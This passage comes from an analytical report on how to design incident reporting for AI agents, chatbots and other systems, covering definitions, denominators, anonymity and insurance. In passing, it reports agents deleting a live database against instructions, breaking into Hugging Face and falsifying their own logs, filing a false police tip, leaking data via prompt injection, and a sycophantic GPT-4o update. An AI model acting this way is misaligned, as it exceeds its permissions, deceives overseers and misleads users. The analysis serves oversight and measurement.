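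The agencies define an SI control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to define the task or maintain human oversight. The actions may happen during development, testing or use, and they need not affect anyone outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

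"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker directed. In a prompt injection, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, and the agencies treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed. Ezell and colleagues use prompt injection as one of their main examples of an agent incident. The table gives one plausible classification of four events under three sets of definitions.

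| Event | OECD | Federal practices | Bouke's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes an agent leak a user's private data | Incident | Not a control incident | Escape |
| An agent tries to enter a forbidden system and fails | Hazard | Near miss, or an incident if it defeated a control on the way | Blocked attempt |
| An agent submits a real form instead of a practice copy, without harm | Hazard | Control incident | Escape |
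| An agent deletes a live database against instructions | Incident | Control incident | Escape |

Excluding attacks makes sense if the purpose is to study how agents behave on their own, but it makes the federal category a poor measure of how often agents cause harm. Classifying an event may also take time, because a company must first rule out an attacker.

The false police tip is also hard to assess under the definition. According to Search Engine Journal, the model's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but not from submitting forms. An assessor would have to decide whether the test had an implicit policy against lying to the police, which it surely did, and whether one spam-filtered message was "significant". The agencies tell organisations to set up their own severity scoring and list incident severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now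 two companies could rate the same event differently and both follow the practices.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises guidance on the evidence companies should preserve after an incident: the model's weights and intermediate versions, the test environment, network logs, and the actions and tool calls that the system rejected. They should also keep time-stamped logs, protected against tampering, so that an investigator can reconstruct the agent's actions and reasoning. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them.

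Rejected tool calls are often what Bouke calls blocked attempts, and the number of blocked attempts is the figure least available in the published record. However, companies need to preserve these calls only as far as necessary to investigate the incident. Those records would show how often an agent was blocked before it escaped in one bad run, but not how often agents were blocked in the thousands of runs that ended well, and estimating *a* requires both.

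The practices also recommend checking, before work resumes, that stronger controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the recorded run. Replay matters because running the agent again may not reproduce the event. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May noted that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions. They also called for common formats for documenting and reporting incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work, so a shared federal record will take some time.

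The TechRadar article objects that the guidance is written for developers and neglects the organisations their agents affect. This criticism is fair about the intended audience but less so about notification, because one of the ten practices is for developers to notify the parties whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target.

### Privacy, security and cost

Step-level logs can contain a lot of private information. If an agent manages someone's email, its log will include messages, names and web pages, and its chain of thought may repeat them. Keeping records only from tests does not fully solve this. In one training incident in Bouke's audit, agents posted users' images to public hosting sites, and the raw log might well include those images. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the federal practices with their privacy duties and existing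 limits on retention before an incident happens.

Detailed logs would also help attackers, and preserving model weights gives them something else to steal. The legal risk goes beyond regulators' fines. Hoefer observes that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when.

These objections apply mainly to raw logs. Bouke's coded rows can omit prompts, targets and methods, and a row such as "attempt 14, out of scope, blocked" is of very little use to an attacker. Ezell and colleagues similarly separate what a report should include from what a company should retain and show to investigators on request. A workable arrangement would be for developers to send the coded rows to an authority and keep the raw logs for a fixed period, giving an independent investigator access after a serious event. Small developers would need some protection even for the coded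 rows, because a rare scenario could identify a customer.

The cost of a full record depends more on labelling than on storage. If the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's scan had 50 steps each, the record would have about 24 billion rows. Software can fill in most of the fields from existing logs, but someone has to define the permitted actions for every task before a program can mark an attempt as out of scope. However much a company spends, the labels will be unreliable where instructions are vague, as they were for the police website.

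Sampling would make the record much less work to keep. A developer could code every run with a suspected escape, plus a random sample of ordinary runs to estimate the missing denominator, the total number of attempts. If a sample of 30,000 independent attempts contained no escapes, the upper bound on the hazard would be about 1 in 10,000. Attempts within one run are not independent, so the developer should sample whole runs and would need more attempts to reach the same bound. It would also have to define an attempt the same way each quarter, or a change in its software could look like a change in its agents.

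## Which system properties make a format workable

Crash reports have produced usable rates for one robotaxi company, whereas disclosures about AI agents have produced a rate only for a single government test. This difference comes mostly from the systems themselves rather than the design of the forms. A robotaxi does one job, on roads where people notice a collision, for an operator that logs every mile. An agent can do anything its tools allow, often inside a company that outsiders cannot observe.

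The table lists nine properties of a system and its setting. Each row gives a format that fails without the property and a case that shows the failure.

| Property | Format that fails without it | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | Closed lists of tasks | The OECD's list has no entry for running commands, which is how Replit's agent deleted a database |
| Measurable exposure | Rates calculated from incident counts | Reports on the TruDi surgical system rose about ninefold, but the FDA's data have no count of operations |
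| Stable version | Trends, and likelihood bins based on earlier tests | Public crash files can omit the software version, so a cluster of crashes may concern software no longer in use |
| Visible harm | Individual adverse event reports | Software marks a diseased patient's scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and nobody files a report |
| Attributable cause | Deadlines that start when a company finds a causal link | German fuel prices rose, although each pricing algorithm may have worked as designed |
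| Enough events | Yearly totals of rare incidents | California could count zero critical safety incidents for years, whether or not the models were safe |
| Independent failures | Risks multiplied across agents | The agents that broke into Hugging Face exchanged messages |
| Many reporters | Anonymised totals | California has so few frontier developers that a short description could identify one |
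| Behaviour that does not change under observation | Rates based on agents' own logs | The Hugging Face agents falsified some of their activity logs |

Some of these gaps come from reporting rules and would be fairly easy to close. Hospitals presumably know how many operations they perform with TruDi, and carmakers know which software a car was running. Changing the rules wouldn't close other gaps, because nobody can tell on the day of the scan that a tumour was missed, and California has too few catastrophes to calculate a rate.

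An analyst can deal with unstable versions by counting each version's incidents separately, but the smaller counts make each estimated rate less certain. With 24 incidents in a year, the true rate plausibly lies between about two-thirds and one and a half times the observed rate. If the developer released a new version every month and each had two incidents, the range for each version would run from about an eighth to more than three and a half times the observed rate.

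### One fault, millions of users

Every user of a chatbot may be talking to the same model, so one fault can reach all of them on the same day. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later, after many users found it sycophantic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance, cites this as an example of a flaw that spreads to every product built on a model. An incident database could record the update as one incident or record each harmful answer separately.

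Suppose that a faulty chatbot update gives the wrong dose of a medicine in 5,000 of 50 million conversations.

| Unit | Count | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 1 | Repairing the product |
| Wrong answers | 5,000 | Calculating a rate (100 per million conversations) |
| Users who received a wrong answer | 4,000 | Sending warnings |
| People injured | 20 | Measuring the harm |

All four counts are correct, and none can be worked out from another. Existing systems count incidents differently. *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of 487 public records on AI agents, gives a campaign one record however many victims it has, so its percentages are shares of records, not of people. The EU's rules for banks group incidents by root cause. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the harm in "a single incident" and, as Gomez and colleagues point out, has no provision for adding related events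 together. If a faulty answer given in 51 separate conversations killed 51 people, lawyers could dispute whether the deaths met the law's threshold of more than 50.

Insurers have fought over the same question for decades. Many policies limit the payment for each loss, and an aggregation clause determines which losses count as one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. In the example of the wrong doses, suppose that each of the 20 injured people wins $300,000 and the policy pays up to $1 million per loss. The insurer pays $1 million if the injuries count as one loss and $6 million if they count as 20. Trout and colleagues suggest that contracts specify the unifying factor in advance, such as whether errors caused by one bad dataset are a single loss.

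Incident formats need a similar rule because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, analysis across incidents requires a common taxonomy and reporting system. A sensible rule would give each root cause one identifier and store the numbers of occurrences, users and injuries under it. When the cause is still unknown, the reporter could group events provisionally by model version and type of failure. The record should keep the separate entries so that they can be regrouped later. *The Agent Incident Registry* handled duplicates this way, merging 115 of its 602 candidate records and preserving every decision. *Whose Risks Count?* starts with a more mechanical rule, joining records that share a database identifier or article URL, and then uses a language model to judge the rest.

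The GPT-4o case is relatively easy to report because the update's release and withdrawal mark its start and end. A continuing condition has no such dates, so a report on one needs to give a rate instead of a count.

### Exposure for a general-purpose model

Car crash rates can be measured per mile driven, but general-purpose AI models have no obvious equivalent of the mile because people use them for short questions, long conversations and tasks that take hours. The main candidates are users, tasks and tool calls (single uses of outside software, such as a web search or a command). The choice can determine whether the incident rate appears to rise or fall.

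| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change in incidents per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 200 | |
| Users | 10 million | 12 million | Up 67% |
| Tasks | 100 million | 300 million | Down 33% |
| Tool calls | 500 million | 6 billion | Down 83% |

Each user gave the product more work, and each task needed more steps. A company that could choose its own denominator would probably choose tool calls.

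Published estimates have the same problem. Trout and colleagues combined several measures of frontier AI incidents into one index and several measures of use into another. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew almost fourfold and use about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. But the incident index mixes press reports, lawsuits and the companies' own moderation figures, while the usage index mixes users, messages, spending and tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Press-reported incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91% over the two years. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message fell by only 12.5% in the one year with data for both.

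The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations that Trout and colleagues tested, so the direction doesn't depend on any one source. The size of the fall is much less certain, and they warn that three yearly data points of this quality cannot support strong conclusions. Tokens are a particularly poor measure of exposure because reasoning models can use many times more of them to produce a slightly better answer.

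A better denominator is the number of opportunities for the harm in question. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* does this in its study of chatbots and self-harm, where exposure is the number of conversations in which US users seek support. No public source counts these conversations or the harmful responses, so the analysts combined three kinds of evidence:

- estimates of how many people in the US use chatbots each week
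- OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent
- OpenAI's tests of how often its models respond badly in difficult conversations of this kind

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

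On these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation while total harm grew. The estimate is fragile because it applies OpenAI's percentages to every other chatbot and treats difficult test conversations as typical. The framework's simulation assigns a weight of 59% to the conclusion that exposure grew while harm per conversation fell, and 32% to "unclassifiable". Each provider could greatly improve the estimate by publishing the number of relevant conversations and the number of harmful ones.

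Providers would also have to measure the same thing. OpenAI reports signs of mental illness as a share of weekly users. Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and reported severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than 1 in 1,000. As Gomez and colleagues note, these categories overlap but are not identical, so nobody can compare or add the two companies' figures.

Tasks are probably the best main denominator for agent incident rates, because each task has an operator, a set of permissions and an end. Tool calls are a useful second denominator, since more can go wrong in a longer task. Companies should also count tasks with internet access separately.

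### Open-weight models without a central monitor

A company that hosts a model can count the model's tasks and look up its failures. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a user who reports a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the logs. The developer of an open-weight model has neither the task count nor the logs for copies that run on other people's computers.

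*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much weaker the substitutes for official records are. The paper uses California's official records of miles driven for automated vehicles, but for deepfakes it uses the number of stars on eight leading open-source tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A star is a public bookmark, and its weight in the calculation halves every 24 months, so 10,000 stars from two years ago count as 5,000.

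A star is a poor measure of use. One person may star a tool and never run it, while another stars it and makes thousands of videos with it. If every user made twice as many deepfakes and harm doubled as a result, the number of stars would stay the same, so the calculation would wrongly show that each use had become twice as harmful.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models of this kind cannot determine risk on their own. They recommend that experts use the data to place each type of harm in one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "endemic and unmitigated". Assigning a phase requires less precise data than estimating a rate, but readers may mistake the experts' judgement for a measurement. In one of their examples, an AI Incident Database blog post called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim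 to a "study".

A business that hosts open-weight models for customers can count tasks as easily as OpenAI can, so partial counts are possible. An agency could follow a fixed group of these hosts for several years, much as health agencies track flu through a sample of clinics. But criminals would avoid those hosts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* leaves cyberattacks and deepfake scams unclassified, partly because attackers do not declare their activity and failed attacks go unreported. Reports from victims will probably remain the main source on deliberate misuse of open-weight models, and they can show how much known harm occurred but not the rate per use.

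### Bins with only three reporters

Bins protect a company's exact figures only if readers cannot work out those figures from other information. For example, if an agency publishes a bin for each of three developers and the industry total, readers might be able to use the total to narrow the range for each developer.

| Developer | Published bin | Only possible value if the total is 13 |
|---|---|---|
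| A | 1 to 10 | 1 |
| B | 1 to 10 | 1 |
| C | 11 to 100 | 11 |

The lowest values in the three bins already add up to 13, so readers can work out every company's number from the total. With a hundred companies in each bin, they could usually learn almost nothing about any one company from a total. Press coverage can also narrow a bin. If developer A had already disclosed eight incidents, readers would know that "1 to 10" meant eight, nine or ten. Leaving out the names would not help much if the form also included usage, because people in the industry know roughly which developer is the largest.

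Trout and colleagues call anonymising and aggregating incident data "an eminently solvable engineering problem". Their main precedents are aviation and anaesthesia, where many people and organisations contribute data. They also report that three providers account for over 80% of foundation model deployments. Their optimism is therefore reasonable for the thousands of businesses that use AI agents, but not for the few developers of the underlying models.

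Waiting a year and publishing a combined figure for several quarters would protect developers a little more. If that is not enough, an agency has to choose between publishing named figures and keeping the exact numbers confidential. Bins are still useful when a company doesn't know its exact number, but an agency should not claim that they make three companies anonymous.

### What insurers need from incident data

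Insurers have a direct interest in better data, and people who write about AI insurance often have a stake in the market. The corresponding author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers AI insurance. The other authors include staff of insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI. They call for a shared incident database and compulsory disclosure of severe incidents, both of which would help insurers price policies. But they also acknowledge evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information.

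Trout and colleagues' best precedent for pooled data is the Closed Claims Project, in which US insurers and anaesthetists analysed confidential malpractice claims to find safer practices. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other medical advances presumably contributed, but Trout and colleagues cite research that treats the project as a major cause.

Trout and colleagues make the amount of use an explicit part of the expected loss:

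expected loss = severity × probability per unit of use × amount of use

They would measure use directly, for example by counting requests to a model, because a company's revenue is a poor measure of how much it relies on AI. They also note that public incident databases rarely include exact costs. Until more loss data exist, they suggest estimating probability from tests of the particular system, and severity partly from similar accidents that didn't involve AI.

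These estimates can be accurate for each customer and still be badly wrong for the insurer as a whole. Suppose that 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. The expected total is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the actual total will usually be between $4 million and $16 million. If one fault in a shared model would cause all the losses at once, the total is zero in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The chance of ten years without a loss is then about 90%, so such a record would be very weak evidence that the insurer's risk is low.

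Bouke notes that agents can also fail together without communicating, because they share a model, an environment or a difficult task. If 1,000 independent agents each have a 0.1% chance of escape, the chance that at least one escapes is about 63%. If they all respond to one trigger, that chance could be as low as 0.1%, but all 1,000 would escape together.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists independent losses among six conditions for insurability. The researchers compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that dependence on a few foundation models is the only new obstacle. They coded insurers' public statements, which may differ from what their contracts pay. Their evidence also overlaps with the other report, because they rely partly on Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who co-wrote that report.

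An incident form for businesses should ask for the underlying model and its version. With that information, an insurer could see whether 40 claims came from 40 mistakes or from one. It would also help insurers apply the exclusions many of them now use for upstream model failures, which require logs to separate a fault in the model from a mistake in the customer's own software. For now, Trout and colleagues consider the risk of correlated losses low or manageable. Many developers keep a backup model from another provider, which reduces the damage from an outage but not from an error that nobody notices.

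Incident counts are of little use for pricing very large AI losses, so Trout and colleagues recommend detailed scenarios that specify the event, how the losses would spread and the probable maximum loss. They expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for AI catastrophes above $50 billion, and current standalone AI policies pay at most $50 million. Nuclear power gives some reason to think insurers can estimate rare, severe risks. Insurers once estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which a later study found was roughly right, whereas a government report from the period had put the figure at one in 20,000. The insurers invested in site inspections and engineers, but AI models change far faster than reactors.

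### A monthly filing for a coding agent

Suppose a company hosts a coding agent and files a short report each month. It counts a run as out of scope if the agent tries at least once to do something its operator has not permitted. The company separates attempts from effects, as Bouke recommends.

| Item | Count | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000,000 | | |
| Runs with an out-of-scope attempt | 50 | 25 per million runs | 19 to 33 |
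| Runs in which an attempt took effect | 5 | 2.5 per million runs | 0.8 to 5.8 |
| Yield (effects ÷ attempts) | 5 of 50 | 10% | 3% to 22% |
| Catastrophes | 0 | | 0 to 1.5 per million runs |

The last row uses the 3/n bound. After 2 million runs in a month without a catastrophe, the upper bound is 1.5 catastrophes per million runs, or three a month, so one such month is extremely weak evidence of safety. To bring the bound down to one catastrophe a year, the company would need 72 million runs without one, which would take three years at the current rate.

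These ranges assume that the runs are independent. If the 2 million runs were 20,000 groups of 100 near-identical runs, the company would have only 20,000 independent trials, and the upper bound would rise from three catastrophes a month to 300. *The Agent Incident Registry* shows a similar effect in real data. Of its 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved actual harm, with a conventional 95% range of 20–29%. The range widened to 15–38% once the analysis accounted for records sharing a source.

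A model update on the 16th of the month would make the combined figures misleading.

| | Old version | New version | Whole month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| Runs with an attempt | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Runs with an effect | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Attempts per million runs | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Effects per million runs | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Yield | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Upper bound on catastrophes per million runs | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

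The monthly rate of 25 attempts per million runs is an average of the two versions. The new version attempts to go out of scope four times as often as the old one, and the barriers stop the same share of those runs as before. If nothing else changes, the company should expect 80 runs with an attempt and eight with an effect next month. Its upper bound for catastrophes also doubles, from three a month to six, because only the last million runs used the new version.

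The change can be detected much sooner from blocked attempts than from effects. If both versions were equally safe, effects would split at least as unevenly as one and four 37.5% of the time by chance, while attempts would split at least as unevenly as 10 and 40 less than once in 40,000 times. A company that reported only effects could easily dismiss the increase as bad luck.

The filing therefore needs one column for each version. A company that updates its model every two weeks would never have much more than a million runs per version, so it might reasonably combine versions that differ only slightly, but it should explain why and publish the separate figures too. The filing must also define a run. If the company started splitting each long run into two short ones, the number of runs would double and the reported rates could fall by up to half, even though the agent hadn't changed.

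### Matching formats to systems

The table matches each kind of system with the most suitable format and the strongest objection to it.

| System | Format | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi fleets | Crash reports, plus monthly mileage by city and software version | The operator supplies both the crashes and the miles |
| Driver assistance in private cars | Crash reports to find defects, and insurance claims to compare models | Claims may not show whether the assistance was on |
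| Diagnostic software | Regular accuracy checks by patient group, plus individual reports of unexplained errors | Many patients never receive a confirmed diagnosis |
| Hosted chatbots | Harmful responses as a share of relevant conversations, with limits that trigger an alert | Better detection makes the product look worse |
| Hosted agents | Monthly filings by version, plus a report on each serious effect | The company decides what was out of scope, and the agent may hide attempts |
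| Open-weight models | Reports from hosts, businesses and victims, with expert judgement of the trend | There is no reliable denominator |
| Possible catastrophes | Written scenarios with probability ranges that assessors label as judgement | Competent teams may differ by a factor of 1,000, and no outcome will show who was right |

Companies supply most of the numbers in these formats, and random audits would probably do more than extra form fields to make those numbers trustworthy. An auditor could choose 500 agent runs at random, check them against logs from the systems the agent used, and publish how often the company's labels were wrong. This sample would test the labels for ordinary runs but would probably contain no attempts, so the auditor should also check every run that the company or an outsider had flagged.

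When a chatbot company improves its detection software, it can run the old and new versions on the same sample of conversations. If the old version finds 50 harmful responses and the new one finds 80, the company knows that the new software alone would raise its reported rate by 60%, and it can adjust the earlier figures. Hospitals can find some missed diagnoses by asking a second radiologist to reread a random sample of scans that the software marked as clear. This costs money, and two radiologists can miss the same disease, but rereading finds errors that nobody would otherwise report.

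The objection is largely right for catastrophes. A scenario with a probability range cannot show that one developer is safer than another, so an agency should not use it to compare them. The scenario can still help identify earlier steps, such as the theft of a model's weights, that developers can report when they happen.
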